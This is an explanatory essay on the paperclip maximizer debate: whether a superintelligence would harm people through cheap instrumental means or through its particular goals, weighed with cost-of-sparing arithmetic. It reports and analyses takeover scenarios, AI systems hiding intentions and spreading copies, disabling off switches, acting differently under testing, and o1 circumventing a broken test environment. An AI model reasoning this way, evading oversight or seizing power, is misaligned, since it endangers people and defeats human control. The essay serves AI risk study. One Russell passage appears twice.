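# Would advanced AI harm people as a by-product of its cheapest means, or because of its particular goals?

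## What is the dispute about?

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers making a big mistake when they design the system's goals. The system then turns the whole Earth, and after that a growing part of space, into paperclip factories. Nobody could live on such an Earth, although the goal has nothing to do with people.

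Writers on AI risk draw two different lessons from the story. The cheapest-means view is that the choice of paperclips hardly matters, because almost any ambitious goal takes matter, energy and freedom from interference. A system with quite a different goal would treat people in much the same way, because the course of action that takes the least resources, time and risk uses up what people need or removes them as an obstacle. The particular-goals view is that people come to harm because making paperclips is the system's only goal. A system that also gave people a little weight might well leave them alone, since sparing them would barely hinder its other goals.

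### The terms

A machine can have a goal without having feelings. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue aims at checkmate in the sense that it works out where each possible move might lead and picks the moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. It need not want checkmate the way a person wants food. A *final goal* is something a system values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. The paperclip maximizer's final goal is paperclips, and its instrumental goals include getting wire and electricity and staying switched on.

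Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and having that skill doesn't determine which ends a system pursues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrates this with an example. If aliens credibly promised a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make large numbers of them. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It leaves open which goals are easy to build into a machine, as Bostrom notes, and which goals real training methods tend to produce.

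In the same paper, Bostrom named the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that a few instrumental goals serve a very wide range of final goals. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, getting better technology and acquiring resources. All five are useful to a system whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi, just as they are to the paperclip maximizer.

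A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at almost every task. A *misaligned* system has goals that conflict with what its developers intended. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count. *Takeover* means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. Ryan Greenblatt uses the word in roughly this sense in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, and he excludes cases where AI systems acquire power by paying people for it and mostly keep their side of the deal. *Indifference* means placing no value, positive or negative, on what happens to people, so a system that hates people or is even very slightly fond of them is not indifferent.

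### How the idea developed

The paperclip maximizer began as a warning about goals. In 2003, Bostrom advised giving the first superintelligence a philanthropic top goal, and he used the paperclip machine as an example of what might happen if its makers chose the wrong one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) shifted the focus to means in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and acquiring resources.

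His example was a chess robot, which will try to stop anyone from switching it off because it can't play chess once it is off. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) added that the robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. More resources help with almost any goal, he said, "and you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them. But he still thought an AI's goals mattered. He described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he ended the lecture by asking designers to build in human values.

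Bostrom's 2012 paper combined the two ideas. If orthogonality holds, nobody can count on a very intelligent system to become kind on its own, and if convergence also holds, even a system with a harmless goal may still get in people's way. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger readership. In it, he called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating such a machine (quoted by the economist Henry Thompson in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

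Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put the case most starkly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that the issue is "not malice, but indifference". Their prediction depends heavily on developers racing to build superintelligences that do not care about people. In that case, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dire outcome that is "relatively insensitive to the details of the AI's steering target".

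### Three kinds of harm

*By-product harm* is unintended harm from using resources or changing the environment. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots come to do most of the world's producing and consuming. In region after region, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops, so food runs short and most of the remaining people starve.

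*Expedient harm* is harm that a system does on purpose because it makes gaining or keeping power easier. In an example from Scientific American, a robot told only to fetch coffee disables its own off switch, or kills anyone who might interfere, and it needs no ill will toward people to do so. *The Problem*, a statement by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, says that for a system set on moving a ball up a hill, people in the way are obstacles in the same sense as a wall.

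*Goal-driven harm* results from a system's particular final goal, and most other final goals would not produce it. For example, the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry describes an AI that aims to increase the number of smiles in the world and alters every human face to make it smile.

The boundaries between these kinds of harm are not sharp. Bostrom remarks in a footnote to the 2012 paper that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". A system that removed people as threats would do expedient harm, while one that used them as resources would do by-product harm. The same goal can also lead to different kinds of harm. The smile machine might instead fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, in which case people would lose their planet much as they would to the paperclip factories.

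John Clark Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that people would die passively and incidentally, because they would fight back. Critch and Tsimerman's story partly supports him, since it shows how by-product harm can lead to expedient harm once its victims resist. They class the story as unintentional killing, but when some of the hungry humans protest violently, the machines kill them "as pests".

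### Why the two views are not opposites

Which means is cheapest depends on the goal. The dispute therefore can't be settled just by assigning by-product and expedient harm to the cheapest-means view and goal-driven harm to the particular-goals view, then comparing how likely they are.

Thorstad objects that Bostrom's statement of the convergence thesis conflates what would help with many goals and what many agents will actually pursue. An agent might never seek power even if power would be useful to it. Similarly, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, so by his own values he would lose more than he gained.

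A reader's comment under Greenblatt's Redwood Research post gives some numbers to play with. Suppose an AI system counts the killing of a living human as −1 and a star that it can use for its own purposes as +1,000. Killing all eight billion people then costs it as much as losing eight million stars. That is a lot of stars, but the Milky Way alone has more than a hundred billion. If the system can spare everyone by slowing its expansion a little, and loses fewer than eight million stars by the delay, then sparing them has become its cheapest means. Its technology and its surroundings are just what they were before. It would still not be generous: a star in human hands is worth only +10 to it, so people would get what they need to live and little more. (The commenter put the chance that training produces preferences of this sort at about 1 percent.)

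Both camps accept that an AI's goals affect whether it would harm people. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the "almost" in "almost any goal", and grant in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a smarter-than-human AI could care deeply about people. Soares's forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* confines its argument to an AI that is "truly indifferent to humanity". It says an AI would not kill humans if it cared about them and enjoyed having them around more than whatever it could build from their parts. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that an AI whose final goals match human goals would defeat its own goals by disempowering humanity. Greenblatt thinks literal extinction is unlikely even after a takeover, but he expects that all humans would die if misaligned AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive of any kind to keep humans alive.

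So the two camps agree about the paperclip maximizer. They disagree about how likely an AI is to be indifferent to people, and about what would change if it had *slight care*, a very small positive weight on human survival among its goals. A central point of Yudkowsky and Soares's *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of their supplement, is that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. Greenblatt thinks an AI is a good deal more likely than not to have some small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them itself or because others who care would reward it for sparing them. He thinks a tiny motive could be enough to prevent most deaths that are a by-product of industrial expansion, but would probably do little to protect people whose deaths make a takeover easier, or to stop a system that actively wanted people dead.

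*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection to the paperclip thought experiment. Convergence scenarios tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas today's models learn from texts that express many different human goals and values. This is a fair criticism of the thought experiment as a description of real systems. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who already picture a superintelligence that cares about up to ten million strange things, none of which would be best served by "today's humans being happy and alive and free". Having many values protects people only if their survival is one of those values and carries enough weight.

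### Two tests

Given any story in which AI harms people, two thought experiments help to show where the harm comes from.

One way to test whether a harm depends on an AI system's particular goal is to imagine giving the system a different final goal while keeping its abilities, surroundings and options the same. The paperclip maximizer would still cause harm with many other goals, including Bostrom's examples of calculating the decimals of pi and counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Even a system whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips can make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as this doesn't set back any other goal it has. But a system whose goal gives enough weight to human survival would not kill everyone.

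The result of a swap therefore depends on which goals one swaps in. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes convergence by drawing the final goal at random, without favoring any outcome, which represents complete ignorance about the system's goal. Someone who thinks that training on human writing makes some goals much more likely than others will weight the goals differently and may get a different answer. The face-altering machine is an easier case, because a system with almost any goal other than producing smiles would have no reason to touch anyone's face.

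One test is whether the harm would disappear if the AI kept its final goal but a harmless route served that goal as well as the harmful one. Thompson describes a paperclip maximizer that gives human welfare zero weight and needs zinc, which humans own. It does best by stealing the zinc without being punished, next best by buying it, and worst by stealing it and being punished, so a credible threat of punishment is enough to make it buy, with no change in its goal. The threat makes the harmful route less attractive, whereas the test makes the harmless one more attractive, but only the comparison between them matters to the machine's choice. Bostrom describes a shift in the opposite direction, in which a system that calculates pi may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most decimals, but will turn on them once it expects more decimals from destroying them.

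By both tests, the paperclip maximizer's harm seems to come from its means, provided that every substitute goal also gives no weight to people. But a system that valued harm for its own sake would still cause it if harmless means were just as easy, because no harmless means could achieve its goal.

In the levelled case, where the harmful and harmless routes take exactly the same resources, the paperclip maximizer has no reason to prefer either, so chance or some accident of design settles which it takes. Giving people even slight weight would tip the choice in their favour. The more extra resources the harmless route requires, the more weight the system must give people to choose it. How much slight care could achieve therefore depends heavily on the *cost of sparing people*, the share of its attainable resources that a system gives up by leaving them alive.

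## Why would an AI system that is indifferent to people harm them?

An indifferent system would not give up even a tiny benefit to spare people, so any gain from harming them would be reason enough to do it. Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* describes two such gains, energy and safety from rivals.

### Energy and rivals

The argument from energy has five steps:

1. The system is indifferent to people and to all other sentient life.
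2. It can achieve its goals better with more resources.
3. Living things contain usable energy, and the system can get more energy out of them than it spends on collecting it. The Sun contains far more.
4. The system can use both, so it has no reason to leave either alone.
5. Burning living things for fuel kills people. So does enclosing the Sun in solar collectors or taking it apart, because the Earth then freezes.

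The argument from rivals also starts from indifference, but adds two different steps:

1. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the one that already exists.
2. Killing people is easier than making everything the system owns safe against such a newcomer, and easier than watching people closely enough to stop them from building it.

Soares calls the result "overdetermined" because he thinks either argument would be enough alone. The energy argument predicts by-product harm, and the rival argument predicts expedient harm. A critic who showed that living things are not worth burning would still have to explain why the system would put up with people who can build its competitors. But the arguments are not fully independent, since both assume that the system is indifferent to people and powerful enough to harm them in these ways. The energy argument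 also needs a system that always has a use for more energy, while the rival argument applies even to a system with modest goals, because it could still lose everything to a rival.

Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people could kill them by burning the biosphere for energy, even if the gain were small. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't redone for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would yield roughly as much energy as ten days of sunlight. He thinks this could still matter because extra energy early on could speed up the system's thinking or its space probes, and probes that leave sooner can get to more of the distant galaxies that are constantly passing out of reach. He also doesn't think people would be safer because there is so much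 more energy elsewhere, since a system that mines the asteroids can burn the biosphere as well, provided that it gets back more energy than it puts in.

Soares starts from Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The remark is slightly misleading, because human bodies contain very little matter, and in Soares's argument people might well die because they have lost the Sun. Yudkowsky was more careful in a list of questions that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered on his blog. He described leaving people alive as an opportunity cost, because the system gives up whatever else it could have done with them and their surroundings. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

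In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that an AI would give up so little by sparing people that even a tiny preference for sparing them would outweigh the loss. Soares replies that this is a different subject, since he is only arguing about utter indifference. He acknowledges, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that his argument can't show by itself that AI will probably kill everyone. That conclusion also requires showing that AI is unlikely to care about people at all, and he thinks that making it care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

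Another commenter argues that even an indifferent system could stop people from building a rival without killing them, because several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with a human body. This weakens the argument that such a system would kill people to prevent a rival, but doesn't refute it. The system would still choose killing if that took fewer resources, and it is hard to say which option would take less when both would take very little.

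People often object that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that cows are safe partly because nobody can yet turn their parts into something more useful than a cow. The horse example gives some support to both sides, because the population fell when horses stopped being useful, but the species survived because some people like having them around.

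In *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them and try to protect them. Chimpanzees lose their habitat because other people want land and wood. This is a better warning than the horse example against relying on an AI to care slightly about people. But it fits a world of many AI systems, some caring and some indifferent, more closely than it fits a single system that weighs its fondness for people against its other goals.

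### Speed, reliability and independence

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, whatever its final goals, would prefer plans that are more likely to work, other things being equal. It would therefore prefer faster plans, and plans in which other agents make few or no decisions that matter. An indifferent system would give no weight to human deaths when comparing plans. If a plan that spares everyone had a 98.9 percent chance of success and a plan that kills everyone had a 99 percent chance, it would pick the second.

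An indifferent system may harm people to save time, because many ways of sparing them are slow. To spare them, it might have to move its industry off the Earth before expanding it, or limit its factories so that they don't overheat the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a plan that takes a week leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong than one that takes a century. They also think that people might build a competing superintelligence at any time, and that this could push a young AI to act before it is ready.

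A system that wants its plans to work reliably has a reason to remove people, since they can switch off computers and fire nuclear weapons at factories. But it may also hold off attacking them for a while, because an attack might fail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the system to hide its intentions and spread copies of itself before doing anything people would notice.

An AI that relies on human workers to run its power stations has a reason not to kill them, because it would lose its electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to end this dependence by building its own mines, factories and supply chains, perhaps starting with hired people who each do a small task without knowing what it is for. After that, killing the workers would no longer cut off its electricity.

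The steps that Yudkowsky and Soares list include removing people's ability to set off nuclear weapons near the system's infrastructure and their ability to create competing AIs. People could survive losing both, but they would die if killing them were the easiest way to remove those abilities, or if the system later used up the resources they need to live.

### The cancer cure

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example in which the goal is good and nobody threatens the machine. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019), which Thorstad quotes, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way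 to test the compounds.

Stuart Russell describes a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives tumours to all eight billion people so that it can test many treatments at once. There is good reason to hurry, since cancer kills about nine million people a year, or one every 3.5 seconds. But anyone who wanted a cure because they cared about those people would reject this plan. The machine adopts it because its only goal is to minimise the time until there is a cure, so the harm to people doesn't count against the plan.

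It is hard to say whether the machine's goal or its means causes the harm. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would not give anyone a tumour, which suggests that the goal is to blame. But it would also have no need to do so if it kept its goal and could test the compounds just as quickly on simulated tissue, and this points to the means. A machine with a different goal would do something else to people, but if it gave them no weight, it would be just as ready to use them.

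*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces such disasters to the standard practice of building machines to pursue a fixed objective. People can't state their preferences completely, and the more competent the machine, the more damage the omissions cause. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from people's behavior. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off, and it generally avoids changing things whose value to people it doesn't know.

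Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of Russell's claim about fixed objectives. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the machine brought them about, as when a designer rewards an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. The designer's true preferences are r\*, and the machine maximizes a stand-in, r̂. For the results to stay above a safety threshold, the stand-in must contain at least this much information about the true preferences:

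I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D / p

D is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, so it is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. The other quantity, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is one in a billion, the designer needs to supply something like a billion safe outcomes, because nearly all of them will turn out to be impossible. With too little information, a sufficiently capable machine does worse than one that acts at random, since a robot acting at random would just fall over.

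The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help you work out the value of any other. This is a strong assumption in the cancer case, since anyone who knows that giving everyone tumours tomorrow would be terrible also knows that doing it next year would be. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value, and argue that the information required would still be enormous. That depends on how broad the groups are. If a few general rules were enough to separate safe outcomes from unsafe ones, a capable machine could almost always reach some outcome in a safe group, so p would be close to one and dividing by it would make little difference.

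Thorstad replies to Russell, in effect, that machines already know such rules. A designer who had to write a goal in code might well leave out something vital, but language models understand instructions much as people do, including what people leave unsaid. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it said no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering, "not to create unnecessary harm".

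The answer shows that GPT-4o can identify what is wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do. Russell's machine might predict just as well that people would object to tumours, and carry on because its objective doesn't depend on their objections. GPT-4o was also only answering a question. It had no compounds to test, and harming people would not have helped it with that task.

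In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how well such answers predict behavior. Twelve model setups predicted how often they would misbehave in nine evaluations, which covered behavior such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning correct answers when a user pushes back. When a model such as GPT-4o had only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 0.04, or practically nothing. Showing it the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well. The models also understated their harmful behavior more when the question was about themselves. A low correlation means that a model is bad at predicting *where* it will misbehave, so it doesn't prove that a model that refuses in conversation will go ahead in practice.

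Other researchers have directly compared how models judge an action with what they do themselves. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes how a model can judge an action wrong as an observer and then take it as the agent. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested when models stop to ask the user for permission. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 percent of cases when judging a proposed action, but in only 4.2 percent when it had to do the task itself. (The comparison is imperfect because the second version never mentioned permission, though the model could always ask.) In *SEAM* (2026), agents that operate a computer through its screen could recognize most of the harms they went on to cause when asked about the same pages. Some failures were closer to forgetfulness than to bad values. When the crucial fact had appeared several screens earlier, agents said to stop in only 2 to 14 percent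 of harmful tasks. Models may also behave better when they know they are being watched. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behavior.

Thorstad's evidence is therefore weak, but his conclusion could still be right. Wrongly clicking "confirm" is a far less serious error than giving everyone cancer. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also reports that two Claude models don't have this gap between words and actions. In its coding tasks, a single sentence stating whether the goal or the rules came first prevented every case of cheating. This partly supports Thorstad's view that clear instructions can be very effective, at least with current models on small tasks.

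### Goals that can be satisfied

Soares's energy argument depends on the system always having a use for more resources. A goal is *open-ended* if more resources always help with it, at least a little, and *satiable* if at some point they stop helping. The paperclip maximizer's goal is open-ended by definition. People's need for oxygen is satiable. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people who can breathe normally don't stockpile oxygen.

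Yudkowsky (2024) defends this premise in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a reply to people who think that AI will leave the Earth alone because it needs so little of the available sunlight. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that solves hard problems, and he argues that training on such problems produces systems that "go hard", meaning that they keep looking for ways around obstacles.

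Yudkowsky's example is OpenAI's o1 model, which testers asked to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target computer failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 then scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system and used it to start a new copy of the target, with an instruction to print the hidden text. Yudkowsky compares this persistence to that of the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn without any passion for chess. A version that let its opponent have a pawn when it was certain to win would be more complicated to build.

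These examples are good evidence of persistence, but a system can pursue a limited goal persistently, even ruthlessly. The hidden text was a limited goal, and a chess game ends at checkmate. Stockfish doesn't take over other computers to win more games.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in If Anyone Builds It that an AI with many satiable goals and one open-ended goal can never be fully satisfied. Even an AI with a single limited goal, such as wanting a particular car to be red, could keep using energy to make sure the car is red and to build defenses in case anyone tries to paint it blue. Similarly, Bostrom describes an AI that keeps checking that it has made the right number of paperclips.

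Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could just make an AI lazy. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that a lazy AI could change itself or build a successor that isn't lazy, much as a lazy person might be happy to create a hard-working servant. This shows that laziness alone wouldn't rule out such a successor, but not that a lazy AI would choose to build one, since designing a new superintelligence seems like a lot of work for a small job. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they add that developers could penalize an AI in training for trying too hard, but predict that the result would be a "surface patch" that fails at superintelligence. They take past research to suggest that pursuing a goal as hard as possible is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pursuing it just a little. Marklund and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint. They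 prove that, under certain conditions, limiting how strongly a machine pursues a flawed objective can give better results than having no machine at all, though it also limits how useful the machine can be.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* starts from the possibility that the goals AIs pick up by accident will be easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score from whatever grades its work, and its developers could simply give it one. The post compares this to hunger. Almost anyone will lie or steal if they have no other way to eat, but people with enough food don't need to.

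Suppose that developers promise the AI something it values at 99 percent of the best possible outcome, as long as they don't catch it undermining them. A takeover is then worth trying only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the AI's confidence that the developers will keep their promise. If the AI is 90 percent confident that they will, the takeover needs more than about an 89 percent chance of success.

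This is a serious objection to the idea that any unintended goal leads to conflict, but Redwood Research does not expect the method to work once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity. It could also backfire. If an AI mostly wants high scores but also has some ambitious goals, satisfying its desire for scores may leave the ambitious goals to determine what it does. Developers also first have to find out what the AI wants. When the procedure was tried on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, but this is weak evidence because models describe themselves so badly.

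The two sides have different AI systems in mind. Redwood Research is mainly concerned with an AI whose goal is a number in a computer and that cannot yet overpower its developers. Yudkowsky and Soares mean a superintelligence whose goals may require only a solar system or a galaxy. They think even these limited goals would probably be fatal to people, because the system starts out on Earth and the simplest way to reach the other resources is to use up Earth's first. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival.

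Still, it matters how much a system gains from its last few resources. The machine with the red car might become very slightly more certain of the car's color by taking the Earth apart. That gain would be reason enough if the machine were indifferent to people, but even slight concern for them might well outweigh it.

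## What would it cost a superintelligence to leave people alive?

Suppose that everything a system could ever gain is worth 1 to it. Sparing people costs it a share *c* of that total, and their survival is worth *w* to it. It ends up with 1 − c + w if it spares them and with 1 if it doesn't, so it spares them when

w > c

An indifferent system gives zero weight to people's survival, so it would not give up anything to spare them. A system that slightly dislikes people gives their survival negative weight, so it would rather be rid of them even if sparing them required no sacrifice.

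The rule assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much to the system, which is true of the paperclip maximizer. For a system with mostly satiable goals, the last billionth of its resources is worth much less than a billionth of their total value, so it loses less by sparing people than the figures below suggest.

### Sunlight

The easiest cost to calculate is the light. By the time sunlight gets as far as the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 150 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere, with both distances in metres, gives

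πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives rounded figures close to this. The Sun gives out 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of that fall on the Earth, or 5 parts in ten billion.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* considers a superintelligence that wants all the Sun's energy and could build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the star. To keep the Earth in daylight, it would have to leave a hole and give up 4.5 ten-billionths of that energy. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare the Earth just because the share is small, as Arnault won't send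 you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

Readers of Yudkowsky's comparison objected that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, and one thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. He couldn't send $77 to everybody, because eight billion such gifts would cost more than $600 billion, but a superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare. Yudkowsky was making a narrower point. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, he writes, and whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. The comparison is a good answer to people who think that a system will leave the Earth alone just because the Solar System is big, but it gives no reason to think that a system with a slight wish to keep people alive would refuse to spare the Earth.

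People could also live on much less than a whole planet's sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is about a thirtieth of a cent. People would actually need more energy than this, because growing food takes far more energy than the food contains.

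Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that a system would give up the 800 gigawatts only if it cared more about preserving humans than about anything else it could do with the power. They point out that keeping forty-one stones in your house would take you almost no effort, but you almost certainly don't do it. Most people also don't put out the small amount of sugar needed to keep the nearest anthill well fed.

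They add that leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere is harder than it sounds. Collectors that orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does must also move faster, so the system would have to work to keep the gap lined up with the Earth. The collectors would also give off heat. If they released all the energy they caught evenly in every direction, the Earth would get about as much heat from them as it gets from the Sun today, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. The system would have to aim that heat elsewhere. But even if all this work raised the energy lost to a thousand times that of the missing sunlight, the total would still be less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

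The answer changes if the system is short of something other than light. The Earth makes up about 0.2 percent of the planets' total mass but about half the mass of the four rocky ones. A system that never left the Solar System and needed rock to build with would give up a large share of its material by leaving the Earth intact. A system whose goal was to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data center, one of Christiano's examples, would lose nearly everything by sparing it.

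### Delay

Yudkowsky's share is of one star's output, but a system that could travel between galaxies would have far more to gain. Ord estimates that something leaving the Earth today at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies, which together give out about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The Earth's sunlight is about five parts in 10³⁰ of that, which is too little to matter to a system with almost any preferences, and it would mainly lose time by sparing people.

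In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between one billionth and one trillionth more resources by killing people. Most of the gain would come from avoiding delay. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, probably well before it enclosed the Sun, so keeping the Earth livable would slow it down. Christiano guesses the delay would be more like a month than a year. On views like Soares's, where an AI grows much faster, he would expect a delay of hours or days. He calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error by comparison.

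Greenblatt's estimates in his post for Redwood Research are similar. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Either way, he estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boil, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, or "uploads", would take the least, perhaps a trillionth or less, but he counts this as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it on reflection.

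Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt shows how he got from a delay to a share of resources, but Ord's figures make it possible to check. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep passing out of reach for good. Ord calculates that the region anyone on Earth can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and that it loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year. A month's delay therefore costs

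(1/12) × (1 / (5 × 10⁹)) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

or one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt's estimate holds up well. A delay would have to last about five years to cost a full billionth. Christiano's lower figure of one trillionth corresponds to a delay of just under two days. This has an odd consequence for the dispute: if Soares is right that a superintelligence would grow extremely fast, sparing people would cost it less than Christiano expects.

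Ord's calculation depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant form of dark energy drives the expansion of the universe. The speed of the spacecraft barely affects the result, since the proportion lost is about the same for anything between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. The calculation leaves out the fuel that stars burn while the system waits. For a star like the Sun, which has roughly five billion years of fuel left, this adds a loss of about the same size.

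Ord concludes that a civilization has little reason to hurry into space. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch by one part in five billion. The same arithmetic can also weigh against sparing people, because doing so may reduce the system's chance of success as well as delay it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two plans, one with a 98.9 percent chance of success in which everyone lives and one with a 99 percent chance in which everyone dies. The difference is about a thousandth of everything the system could expect to gain, some 60 million times what it would lose by waiting a month.

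So the estimates of a billionth or less apply only if people pose almost no threat. Christiano thinks people would pose almost no threat to a very powerful AI. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. He is much less confident about weaker AIs, for which killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict.

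### Where the decision flips

The table applies the rule to four of these costs. The sunlight column is for a system that never leaves the Solar System, and the last column is for the riskier of the two plans.

| Weight on people's survival | Keeping people as uploads: 1 in a trillion | A month's delay: 1 in 60 billion | The Earth's sunlight: 1 in 2.2 billion | A slightly riskier plan: 1 in 1,000 |
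|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does not spare | Does not spare | Does not spare | Does not spare |
| 1 in 100 billion | Spares | Does not spare | Does not spare | Does not spare |
| 1 in a billion | Spares | Spares | Spares | Does not spare |
| 1 in 100 | Spares | Spares | Spares | Spares |

Yudkowsky and Soares focus on the row for a weight of zero, where the decision stays the same however little the AI would give up by sparing people. Christiano emphasizes that a very small weight can change the decision, and he says the crux is whether an AI would have even a tiny preference about people, for or against them. A faint dislike would be enough to make a system kill people who took nothing from it, as long as killing them also took few resources.

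Both inferences follow from the rule, and they don't conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly, and Christiano disagrees. Their disagreement is about how AI systems get their goals, which the arithmetic can't settle. The arithmetic also leaves open whether a slight preference would work the way the rule assumes.

### How slight is slight?

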